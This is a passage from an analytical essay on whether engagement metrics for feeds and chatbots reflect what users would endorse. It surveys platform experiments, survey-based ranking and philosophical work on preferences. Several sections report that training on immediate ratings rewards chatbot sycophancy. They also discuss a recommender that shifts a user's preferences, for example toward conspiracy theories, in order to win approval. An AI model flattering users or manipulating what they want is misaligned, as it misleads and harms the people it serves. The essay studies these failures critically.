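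Sendhil Mullainathan, who helped create the two-system model, has since worked on a different way to find out what people want. In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) object that relying on revealed preference does little about people's mistakes, while nudging requires assumptions about what is good for everyone. They suggest that algorithms could act as thought partners and help each person get closer to reflective equilibrium, the settled view someone reaches by adjusting their judgements and principles until they fit together. If people need that kind of help, what their reflective system favours at any given moment may differ from what they would endorse after more reflection.

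### People who misjudge their own lapses

The model also assumes that the reflective system foresees how often the impulsive one will take over. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this assumption is weaker than it seems, because people don't need to know p, q and v. They only need to know how worthwhile their visits usually turn out to be, and someone who has used an app for years has had plenty of chances to learn that.

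If people do misjudge their lapses, they can be harmed more than the model allows. Users in the model never do worse than zero on average, because they foresee a bad deal and stay away. But suppose v is 2, W is 1, q is 0.8, and someone believes that p is 0.5 when it is really 0.9. They open the app expecting a utility of 4, stay for 14 items on average, and end up with a utility of −4. Since they don't see this coming, they may do the same again the next day. The assumption of foresight also supports the use of visit counts as evidence that users benefit, because a person who misjudges their lapses can visit often and lose every time. Experiments on self-control can test how common such misjudgements are.

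The harm from a lapse also depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Anwar and colleagues contrast a student who is avoiding exam revision with someone who would otherwise scroll through something worse. A user who sees four unwanted items loses 4 if the outside value, W, is 1, but only 1.2 if W is 0.3. A platform can't see W or p, and W may change from one hour to the next.

Foresight might let people train a bad feed, as well as avoid it, by ignoring tempting items. Shirali works out what this would take. In that model, the reflective system decides whether to engage with an item, the impulsive system determines for how long, and the algorithm responds by showing the items with the highest expected engagement. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose the singer holds their attention for 10 minutes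 at a time and calm music for 4. If they always accept the calm music, they must accept the singer less than 40% of the time for calm music to have the higher expected engagement.

With each refusal, the person gives up something they would have enjoyed now in return for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that people can align the algorithm with their interests if they look ahead beyond a critical horizon, and otherwise end up serving its objective. This horizon can be long, but a small signal that takes the user some effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can shorten it considerably. The proof assumes an algorithm that already knows how each type of user behaves and responds perfectly, so it gives little indication of how long the training would take on a real app.

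### Feeds that change as people use them

For simplicity, Kleinberg and colleagues model a feed that draws every item independently from the same fixed mix. Real feeds usually put the most promising items first. They reply that sessions are short compared with the huge pool of suitable content, so the mix should barely change during a visit. This reasonably answers the worry that a feed will run out of good posts, but it doesn't address feeds that adapt during a session, where watching one celebrity video brings up several more.

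People's interest also changes as they watch. In the basic model, interest is either fully present or gone. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) instead treats interest as running down with extended consumption, partly because a model without this effect would predict that use grows forever when recommendations are consistently good.

Kleinberg and colleagues tried a similar change in an alternative version of their model, in which the value of each successive item falls by a constant proportion. Suppose the first item is worth 2, each later one is worth 20% less than the one before, and W is 1. A person who never acts on impulse watches four items. If half of all items trigger the next one automatically, a person who knows this will try to leave after the third. Average consumption is still four items, because lapses add one item on average. In this version, engagement rises as the content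 becomes more moreish, drops when people decide to stop one item sooner, and then rises again. Utility still falls as moreishness increases, so the basic conclusion holds.

Neither version includes habits that build up across visits, or enjoyment that fades over weeks of similar content. Kleinberg and colleagues name habit formation as a gap and suggest that later models let both the platform and its users adapt.

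In a field experiment, a major short-video platform showed users sleep reminders designed to reduce late-night use. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports that late-night use and overall use both rose, and that the increase lasted. According to the paper, the reminders disrupted the recommender's usual pattern, which allowed it to learn more about what people liked and match videos to them more closely. In the two-system model, a break that fails to reduce use suggests that the content isn't very moreish. That inference would be unsafe here, because the reminders changed the content as well as interrupting the viewing. The closer matches could have given people more valuable videos or videos that were harder to stop watching, and the paper leaves the effect on users' welfare open.

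## The case for replacing or correcting engagement with better measures

Even if engagement sometimes rises while users lose, the problem may be a badly chosen measure that engineers can repair. In 2012, YouTube stopped ranking videos to maximise clicks and began to maximise a combination of clicks and watch time. Misleading titles can attract clicks but are less likely to keep people watching. Cunningham and colleagues cite the company's report that clicks dropped at first but retention rose in the long run.

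Watch time has since become one of the measures that critics want to replace, so a correction may only last until people and software learn to exploit it. Cunningham and colleagues still think platforms have plenty of room to improve. They find wider use of item-level surveys and better scores for quality the most promising steps in the near term.

### Asking a few users and predicting the rest

Only a small sample of users answers surveys about individual items, so a platform trains a model to predict what everyone else would say. It includes these predictions in the ranking score alongside predicted likes and replies. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys, and one reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers.

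Feeds show such a small share of the available items that even a weak predictor, with a correlation of 0.2, can help. Suppose predictions and answers both follow bell curves. The top 1% of items by prediction then average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean prediction. Users' answers about those items would average 0.2 × 2.67, or 0.53, standard deviations above the mean, so a typical chosen item would beat about 70% of all items on those answers. This holds only if the errors are well behaved, because huge ones could erase the gain, as the cliffhangers did in the earlier example with six videos.

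Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey-trained system in daily use. In randomly chosen viewing sessions, Facebook asks users to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video on screen matches their interests. Engineers weight the answers to correct for who saw the survey and who replied, and convert each answer to a yes or a no. They then train a small model to predict these answers, using the main ranking model's predictions as inputs. The system modestly boosts videos that the small model predicts will match and lowers the ranking of videos with low predictions.

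Meta compared this model with the rules it had previously used to infer interests. The accuracy figures it published imply that users said yes to about 39 of every 100 surveyed videos, and they also imply these counts:

| Per 100 surveyed videos | Earlier rules | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Videos picked out as matches | 37 | 41 |
| Picked videos that did match | 18 | 26 |
| Matching videos missed | 21 | 13 |
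| Overall accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |

A rule that always predicted "no match" would have been right for about 61% of videos, making it slightly more accurate than the earlier rules. The new model is clearly better, but more than a third of its picks are wrong.

Meta reports that in a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. If these company figures are right, Facebook had been leaving out videos that people both liked better and engaged with more. But a video can match someone's interests without having their endorsement. A man trying to give up gambling could truthfully answer that a casino video matches his interests very well.

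### The choice of question

Researchers at Meta have also compared survey questions. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduced a question that asks users, straight after a video, how likely they are to return to the platform for more posts like it. They collected about 64,000 answers to it in 18 countries, along with 59,000 to the question about interests and 76,000 to a question about whether the video was worth the user's time. They then tested which answers helped predict whether a person would return the next day.

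| Information given to the prediction model | Correct predictions of next-day return |
|---|---|
| Past behaviour, content and demographics | 78.0% |
| The same, plus likelihood of returning | 83.0% |
| The same, plus match with interests | 78.2% |
| The same, plus worth your time | 78.0% |

Bakhshi and colleagues found that only the question about returning made a significant difference to the forecast. That question asks people to predict the same behaviour the researchers were trying to predict, and someone who can't stop watching could honestly answer "very likely". The result is useful to a company that wants to forecast use, but discouraging for anyone who hopes surveys will bring feeds closer to what people endorse, because "worth your time" comes nearest of the three questions to asking for endorsement. If a platform keeps whichever survey question best predicts return visits, it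 will tend to drop the questions about worth.

The researchers also used predicted answers to the winning question to rank videos in a feed. A video's score got a fixed boost when the predicted chance of a favourable answer was above 0.76, and a penalty that grew the further the prediction fell below 0.38. Predictions in between left the score unchanged. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03%. Users pressed "not interested" 2.6% less and reported content 1.36% less, so they probably saw fewer videos they disliked.

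Bakhshi and colleagues say that these results cover only short-term return and don't establish longer-run value for users. In the abstract of their 2025 preprint, they wrote that engagement signals fail to capture "long-term user satisfaction and retention". In the version published in 2026, they write instead that these signals fail to capture whether a recommendation supports future return.

Other papers distinguish less carefully between engagement and satisfaction. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a week-long test on a short-video platform, in which a ranker trained on questionnaires increased satisfied answers and reduced dissatisfied ones. Time in the app also rose, and the paper treats this as a sign of sustained value to users, though a week is too short to establish that. Two later papers, *Uncertainty as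 Remedy* (2026) and *DrEM* (2026), test refinements of that ranker and list time in the app, likes and retention among their "user satisfaction metrics". In *DrEM*, the refinement raised the retention measure by 0.02% and time in the app by 0.12%. Once time in the app counts as satisfaction, a survey can no longer reveal that people are spending more time there and enjoying it less.

### Scoring quality separately from appeal

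An item's quality score is the same for every viewer. It can come from paid raters, a classifier trained to imitate them, or a rule written by engineers, such as one that lowers the score of copied posts.

Of the ways to correct engagement measures, quality scores have the best long-run evidence. In YouTube's test with tabloid-style videos and Facebook's long holdout experiment, ranking by quality reduced activity at first but increased it later. Workshop participants generally believed that many kinds of quality score increase retention. A likely reason is that clickbait gets attention at first but leads people to expect less from their next visit.

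Many of them had also found that posts with high predicted engagement tended to have low quality scores. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what the rules allow, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. A Facebook analysis from 2020 found that users rated the posts with the widest reach "good for the world" less often than average, and "bad for the world" more often.

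Cunningham and colleagues warn that such patterns are hard to establish from posts that a feed has already selected. Suppose a feed shows a post only if its points for engagement and quality add up to at least 10. A post with a quality of 2 then needs 8 points for engagement, while a post with a quality of 9 needs only 1. Among the posts users see, those of lower quality will tend to have higher engagement, even if the two were unrelated in the full pool. Workshop participants nonetheless felt they had enough evidence of a real conflict between engagement and quality, and some found it stronger for political and health content. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher.

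A score that is the same for everyone can't measure what a particular person would endorse. Platforms also use quality scores to satisfy advertisers, regulators and app stores, who may want different things from users. The difference between the scores and what users endorse is probably small for clickbait, since hardly anyone wants to be tricked into opening a page. It is larger for a label such as "sensationalistic", because some people knowingly enjoy sensational videos and would still say so however long they reflected.

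### Learning from the buttons few people press

A person who mutes a topic or asks to see less of something is telling the platform what they want from future recommendations. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) calls such controls the most robust evidence of long-term value where platforms have it, but adds that only a fraction of users adopt them. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that between one and ten percent of users had opted out of the algorithmic feed. On Facebook, people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

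A model can predict these rare signals for all users, just as it predicts survey answers. In 2022 Facebook began using predictions of which posts users would dismiss with the small X in the corner to rank posts. The share of posts that people called worth their time rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content became 8–10% less common. This is better evidence than a rise in likes, because Facebook checked the result against a measure it had not trained the model to predict. Unlike random surveys, however, controls can be abused. Some people report or dismiss posts to reduce an opponent's reach, so platforms cap how much such actions count.

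In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) used a rarely pressed button, "See less often", to infer what more common actions indicate about value. They treated value as a hidden property that each recommendation either has or lacks for the user. They called the button the anchor and assumed that nobody presses it on something they value.

Suppose people press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value, and never on the others. If they press it on 1.4% of the notifications they have clicked, then 1.4 ÷ 2, or 70%, of those clicked notifications had no value to them, so a click would be a poor sign that someone valued the notification.

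But people often click to find out what a notification is about, and only then decide that they want fewer like it. Suppose that after clicking on notifications they don't value, they press the button 4% of the time. The same 1.4% then implies that only 35% of the clicked notifications lacked value, which makes a click a fairly good sign of value. This estimate depends on how the analyst assumes clicking is related to pressing the button.

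Milli and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied the method to three days of Twitter notifications. They started by assuming that half the notifications had value, then asked how much each action should change that estimate.

| Action | Probability of value, without the link | Probability of value, with the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watching a video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
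| Replying | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Staying on the post for over 12 seconds | 0.25 | 0.95 |

They preferred the second version partly because its results looked sensible. This is a reasonable check, but it makes the method less able to correct anyone's beliefs about which actions show value. Another assumption favours the existing system more directly. To fit the model, they assumed that notifications sent at random had no value to anyone, while half of those chosen by Twitter's algorithm had value. They acknowledge that if the algorithm had been optimised for clicks, people might click on its choices more often for reasons unrelated to value.

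The method's main attraction is that it replaces dozens of arbitrary weights with a few assumptions that anyone can read and dispute. Milli and colleagues chose not to evaluate it by engagement, since that would defeat its purpose. They listed comparing it with users' survey answers as one of several checks still to do. Milli later helped survey Twitter users directly.

### Rating a chatbot's advice after the consequences

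The most obvious fault in the usual measure for chatbots is that it is taken too early. Suppose someone asks which laptop has the port they need. They can judge the tone of the reply immediately, but they only learn whether it was right when the laptop arrives. A confident answer that is right 60% of the time might get an immediate rating of 9 out of 10. After delivery, it would get 9 from the people with the right laptop and 1 from the rest, for an average of 5.8. A more cautious answer that tells the user how to check might get 7 both times. Training on ratings collected after delivery instead of immediately would therefore favour the cautious answer over the confident one.

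Waiting for real consequences would be slow, so *RLHS* (2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates them. Before rating the chatbot's advice, evaluators see a simulated outcome of following it, and developers train the chatbot on those ratings. The paper tested this method in simulations of three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people. Compared with standard training on immediate feedback, the method made users significantly better off and kept their satisfaction high. The paper also reports evidence that the benefit carried over between tasks.

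Hindsight ratings give people more information to judge with, but do less to make them reflect. They work best when one missing fact would settle the question, as with the laptop. If someone asks whether to leave a job, the consequences may take years to appear and depend on many later choices, and the evaluator is judging a simulation that could be wrong. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not be enough for such cases and suggests simulations that adapt as events unfold.

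In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want to measure how users fare after their conversations. They propose that every major provider offer an optional mode trained and evaluated for the user's long-term wellbeing. Their central example is a person who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Each soothing reply is pleasant and perhaps reasonable, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the relationship, and this harm would not show up in ratings of single replies. They see OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates as a sign that training for short-term approval can go wrong.

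Long delays make training difficult. If a user reports less regret after three weeks and 200 replies, the developer doesn't know which replies helped. Anderson and colleagues describe several ways around this, which require different amounts of resources. The least demanding is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's point of view. A more demanding option is to train a model to predict from an unfinished conversation how things will turn out. The most demanding is to compare whole conversations by their later results, ranking one that ends in greater clarity above one that leaves the user wishing they had understood sooner.

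Their users would choose between a concierge that does what it is told, a collaborator, and a coach that challenges them, and could overrule the coach at any time. They offer this choice as an answer to the charge of paternalism, but admit that defaults and labels would still steer people. Choosing the coach would also show what a person wants on reflection, much as setting a time limit on an app does, because the person is asking in advance for a chatbot that will disagree with them.

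The proposal has not yet been tested in a trial, and past use of feed controls suggests that few people would turn the mode on unless the provider promoted it. Anderson and colleagues also address the objection that follow-up questions are noisy and intrude on privacy. They reply that the questions should be optional and minimal, and that providers already shape people's lives by optimising for engagement and retention without checking the results.

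### Whether coming back shows approval

Most repairs to feeds so far depend on retention at some stage. Platforms keep a survey question or a quality score partly because using it brings people back. If retention tracks endorsement poorly, a measure chosen this way could improve the business without making users better off.

The most developed defence of return visits comes from Agarwal and colleagues. In their model, each visit raises the chance of further visits for two reasons. If the content was moreish, the person feels a pull to return that fades quickly. If it was useful or enjoyable by their own considered standards, the effect lasts longer. The rate of visits at any moment is a base rate μ plus a contribution from every past visit:

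contribution = m × a × e^(−a × s) + u × b × e^(−b × s)

Here s is the time since the visit, m is the expected number of extra visits caused by moreishness, and u is the expected number caused by utility. The fading rates are a and b, and a is always larger.

Suppose a is 2 per day and b is 0.1 per day. About 86% of the returns caused by moreishness happen within a day, compared with about 10% of those caused by utility. Half of the returns caused by utility come more than a week later. In this case, a platform that tracks next-day returns, as in the test of survey questions at Meta, would mostly be measuring moreishness.

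Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, enough data on visits can separate the two effects. In tests on synthetic data, recommending by estimated utility served users much better than recommending by engagement. But the mathematics only separates a fast effect from a slow one, and they assume that the slow one is utility. A habit that takes months to fade would therefore look like utility. They leave long-term addictive use out of the model because an addicted user may come back whatever the last visit was like.

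Pinterest, where people save images and links for later, uses a narrower kind of return, in which a user goes back to something they saved. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a method that links each saved item to later revisits and ranks items partly by how likely they are to lead to one. Someone who saves a recipe and later opens it again has formed a plan and carried it out, which is closer to endorsement than more scrolling would be. The paper reports that the change raised the number of active users by 0.1%. The method therefore worked for Pinterest, but that figure doesn't measure whether users were glad to have the items they saved.

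People return to a service for reasons besides approving of it. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) lists habit, compulsion and a lack of alternatives. A randomised test partly solves this problem. If friends and old photos keep people on an app, they do so equally in both groups, so they can't explain why one group returns more.

Randomised experiments that measure retention can still miss harm. Suppose 900 of an app's 1,000 users would stay whatever happened, because their friends or customers are there. A change makes the feed worse for all 1,000, and 10 of the other 100 leave, so retention falls by only 1% even though everyone is worse off. Randomisation also doesn't help when the change itself builds a habit. If an app starts counting the days in a row that someone has opened it, more people may return each day to keep the count going.

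A direct test is whether changes that raise retention also raise satisfaction or wellbeing. Platforms have run such tests and found little or no improvement. In 2018 Facebook began to rank posts by how likely they were to produce what it called meaningful social interactions. In one test, this raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. In other large comparisons of the same change, the effects on satisfaction with the feed were barely significant or not significant. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing between users with the new ranking and a group kept off it for six months.

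Cunningham and colleagues report that even substantial ranking changes typically move wellbeing and similar broad outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,300 people in each group, and detecting 0.01 takes about 157,000. So the lack of visible gains doesn't mean ranking has no effect on people's lives. A small average effect can also hide a large effect on some users, since a 1% change overall might be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Dieting videos, for example, may be harmless to most viewers but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. Still, this evidence doesn't show that the gains in retention came with gains in wellbeing.

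Survey questions about specific experiences detect the effects of product changes better than questions about general wellbeing. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2%, though general wellbeing didn't change. One platform told the workshop that it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers but found it very hard to make people happier overall. Another recommended asking people about a whole session rather than a single post or their life overall. The same reasoning applies to the chatbot follow-ups that Anderson and colleagues propose. The quality of a chatbot's advice should affect whether someone regrets a decision they discussed with it far more than it affects how satisfied they are with life.

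## The case against treating endorsement as a fixed standard

Surveys, quality scores and delayed ratings are meant to approximate what users would endorse, which is possible only if users have definite views. Sceptics doubt that they do, because a person may have no settled view on how to spend an evening until somebody asks. If so, a poor match between engagement and endorsement could result as much from how researchers measured endorsement as from any fault in engagement as a measure.

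### What it is to endorse a desire

In his influential paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that people have desires about their own desires. Someone may want to keep scrolling and also want their wish for sleep to override that urge. When a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. He describes two drug addicts who both crave the drug. The unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to prevail, and feels helpless when it doesn't. The willing addict is glad of the craving and would try to renew it if it faded. By this account, two people with identical records of compulsive scrolling can differ in whether they endorse it.

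But a desire about a desire is itself a desire that the person may not endorse. A man might want to stop enjoying gossip videos only because his colleagues sneer at them, and also wish he cared less what they think. Frankfurt saw no limit in principle to this series, but thought a person could end it by identifying decisively with one desire. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that this doesn't explain why higher-order desires should have any special authority over the others. The man's answer to a survey could reflect any of these desires, and he might not know which.

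Other philosophers appeal to what a person would want if better informed. In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton imagines a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, so milk would make him worse and clear fluids would help. An improved Lonnie, with full and vivid knowledge of his body and circumstances and no errors of reasoning, would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. The test is what the improved Lonnie would want for the actual Lonnie, not for himself, because their needs differ. For example, someone who knew everything would have no use for a chatbot's explanation of tax law, but could still want their ordinary self to read it.

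Railton was describing a person's good, which is closer to welfare than to endorsement, but his adviser is a natural way to explain what "informed and reflecting" means. The result can differ from Frankfurt's. Suppose a woman reads political news for three hours a day and stands wholeheartedly behind the habit because she thinks it makes her a better voter. If it doesn't, she still endorses it in Frankfurt's sense, but her informed adviser might tell her to stop.

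Nobody can interview the ideal adviser, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, doubt that real people could ever reach that adviser's state of mind. They note that the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed a similar ideal observer in 1952 and required it to know and perceive everything.

### Whether a consistent preference lies beneath the mistakes

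Economists have tried to avoid imaginary advisers by working from actual choices and removing the bad ones. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed one such method in 2007 and 2009, which Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe and criticise in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. The analyst records what a person chose and the conditions at the time, including ones that shouldn't matter, such as where an option appeared on the screen. The analyst ranks A above B if the person picks A over B under all conditions, and leaves the pair unranked if the choice changes with the conditions. To rank more pairs, the analyst can discard choices made when something impaired the person's ability to take in information or carry out a decision.

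In an invented example, someone chooses in pairs between sleep, a comedy and a clickbait video.

| Options | Planning in the morning | Deciding at midnight | Deciding at midnight, misled about what the clickbait contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep or clickbait | Sleep | Sleep | Clickbait |
| Comedy or clickbait | Comedy | Comedy | Clickbait |
| Sleep or comedy | Sleep | Comedy | Comedy |

An analyst who uses all three columns cannot rank any of the options. Discarding the choices made under a false impression puts both sleep and comedy above clickbait, but doesn't show which of those two ranks higher. To rank them, the analyst would have to decide either that the person was too tired at midnight to choose well, or that after a night's rest they had forgotten how welcome a comedy is after a hard day.

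Infante and colleagues object to what they call preference purification, which means treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. Sunstein and Thaler rely on it in their case for nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that are meant to leave people better off by their own judgement. Infante and colleagues argue that this approach assumes people contain a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a shell of faulty psychology, and they see no evidence that such an agent exists.

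One example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had been given a mug typically wanted $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money typically valued it at $3.12. The difference is hard to justify, but the experiment doesn't show which price was the mistake. In another study, workers chose free snacks to be delivered a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. People's answers to a survey about late-night videos might also depend on what time they take it.

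Even someone who made no errors might not have a fixed preference. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit a cafeteria displays more prominently, and his double, SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle how to weigh health against pleasure. If they don't, he breaks no rule of good reasoning by taking whichever is more prominent, so his choice can depend on the display just as Joe's does.

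They also examine a famous case in which the statistician Leonard Savage corrected his own preferences on reflection. Savage preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together these preferences broke the rules of his own theory of rational decisions. Savage redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets and saw that 89 of the tickets made no difference to either choice. With the other 11, both choices were between a sure $500,000 and a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million. He preferred the sure $500,000, so he reversed his second preference.

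Infante and colleagues don't object to Savage resolving the conflict this way, but they see no reason to think his answer was the only correct one. He had added a third choice to the two that conflicted and trusted his feeling about that one most. Someone who started from a different comparison might have revised the other preference. Similarly, people reflecting on their use of a feed could reach a different verdict if they thought first about lost sleep than if they thought first about a lonely week.

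The objection also applies to the two-system model of Kleinberg and colleagues, which takes the preferences of the reflective system, the slow and deliberate part of the mind, as the person's own. Infante and colleagues argue that this part evolved later than the automatic part and may mainly assist it, so it need not have a complete set of preferences. But they allow that a two-system model may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. By the same reasoning, it may suit someone who keeps deleting and reinstalling an app better than it suits someone who watches a little more comedy than planned.

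Critics of a fixed standard accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When confusing tariffs lead households to pay more than they need to for the same energy, prices provide an objective ranking of the options. Clicking on a video because of a false title is probably close to this case. Choosing between watching a comedy and going to bed is closer to the mug example, where there is no such ranking.

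Defenders of purification reply that they don't need an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases purification on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of on a hidden process of correct reasoning. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but it doesn't by itself select one result when the attitudes could be made to fit together in several ways, as Savage's could. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends purification, accepts that sound reasoning may leave some options unranked. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden examine his defence at length, but they acknowledge in their reply to him, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

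### What a survey answer depends on

When a platform surveys its users about what they endorse, the answers can depend on how it words the question. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had often found significant differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Answers also differed when the question was whether a post made users angry rather than whether it would make people angry.

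Some of these differences are harmless. A person can like a cruel joke and think the world would be better without it, and both can be firm. These are answers to different questions, so the difference doesn't show that anyone's preferences are unstable. But neither question measures what people would endorse for their own use. The choice of question also affects what the feed promotes, since some questions may favour posts from a user's own political side.

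The answer scale causes a separate problem. Workshop participants said it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales. Posts easily qualify as "worth your time", so the phrase does little to separate somewhat worthwhile posts from very worthwhile ones. YouTube has used a scale with mostly positive options: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

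Changing a survey's rating scale can change which item scores higher. Suppose ten people watch two videos. All ten find the first good, while five find the second outstanding and five find it not good. If the survey asks only whether a video was worth their time, the first might win by ten to five. YouTube's scale scores "not good" as 1, "good" as 2 and "outstanding" as 5, so the first video averages 2 and the second averages 3. The viewers' opinions are the same in both cases, but the scales give different weight to strong enthusiasm, and those opinions can't determine how much weight it should get.

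Asking about happiness instead has the same problem. Infante and colleagues point out that people judging their satisfaction with life give more weight to whatever has their attention, so a survey that opens with questions about screen time could lower the ratings that follow.

### When the product changes the person who judges it

All this would be true even if feeds and chatbots had no effect on people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues study the case where these systems change them. Standard methods for training AI systems assume that a person's reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a score, stays the same. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person's state of mind, which the system can alter.

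In their main example, a system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob is opposed at first, and gives each step without them 10 points and each step with them −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each step with them 100 points and each step without them −100. Before the change, Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later comes to want them, while afterward he wants it always to show them, even if he later loses interest.

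Over three steps, their numbers give these totals:

| Whose scores count | Never show conspiracies | Always show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −300 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

Leaving Bob alone is the best option only by his original standards. Carroll and colleagues compare scoring each step by Bob's current view to training recommender systems for engagement over long periods. Under this scoring, many steps of approval from Bob after the system has changed him outweigh one step of displeasure. They compare scoring everything by Bob's final view to the usual training of chatbots, in which people judge a reply after reading it. Such training can reward sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.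 Delayed ratings work well for advice about laptops, but they have the same weakness if the advice changes what the person cares about.

Holding the system to the user's original preferences doesn't work in every case. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses unhealthy thought patterns. A chatbot trained on his initial judgements would encourage those patterns, although he might otherwise have come to question them. Similarly, if Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, holding the system to his original preferences would keep him a conspiracy theorist.

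The seemingly obvious answer in Bob's case doesn't follow from the scores. Carroll and colleagues give the same mathematical structure to the case of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudges while tired, but once she has energy she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people would side with the influenced Diana and against the influenced Bob, but a formula that used only the scores would have to treat them alike. Carroll and colleagues allow that a fuller description might separate the two cases, though they expect collecting everything relevant to be very hard.

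"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways to define success when preferences change. Each can either reward questionable influence or make the system so cautious that it may do nothing. The paper's examples are small and invented, so they prove such failures are possible but don't show how often real products cause them.

### Comparisons with no single scale

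In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject preferences as the basic target for AI systems, partly because preferences change. They also argue that people build preferences out of values such as honesty, humour and health, and can't always weigh these against each other. For example, someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a prosperous country without political freedom. That person may not prefer either option to the other, but may not consider them equally good either.

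A reward model that gives each reply a single score can't represent two replies that a user can't rank but doesn't consider equal. Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a failing marriage and can't say whether a candid reply or a comforting one is better. If the two were exactly equal, correcting a small flaw in the candid reply should make the person prefer it. If the person still can't choose, the replies were not equal. To represent this with single scores, the model would have to score the comforting reply the same as both versions of the candid one, while also scoring the corrected version above the original, which is impossible. Separate scores for honesty and kindness could represent the case, but they wouldn't determine which reply the chatbot should send.

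Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that training on preferences can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. For a general-purpose assistant, they propose standards that fit its role and are agreed on by the people it affects. A good assistant might have to be honest about the marriage, regardless of which answer the user would rate highest that evening. Such standards give developers a steadier target than one person's changing answers, but only after people have agreed on what a good assistant does. They acknowledge that these standards are often contested.

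### How much of the standard survives

The sceptics have shown that endorsement won't always give a complete ranking, but it may still give a partial one. In the table of night-time choices, sleep and comedy both ranked above clickbait once the analyst had removed the deception, which is enough to criticise a feed that promoted clickbait. But a partial ranking rules out a single figure for how well engagement tracks endorsement, because some pairs of items have no right order for engagement to match.

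Carroll and colleagues apply a similar idea to people who change over time. They propose allowing a policy only if every version of the person that the system could produce rates it at least as highly as having no system. This rules out showing conspiracy theories to Bob, and it stops the trainer from nudging Diana because her tired self objects. A feed that added fact-checks could also fail if the conspiracy theorist it might have created disliked them. The rule avoids favouring one self over another, but it often permits only inaction.

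Another reply is to check whether several imperfect measures agree. Suppose a survey, a later judgement and a self-imposed limit each have a 70% chance of correctly showing whether someone endorses their use of an app, and their errors are independent. When all three agree, they are right about 93% of the time, but they agree in only 37% of cases. If they all make the same errors, their agreement is no more reliable than a single measure.

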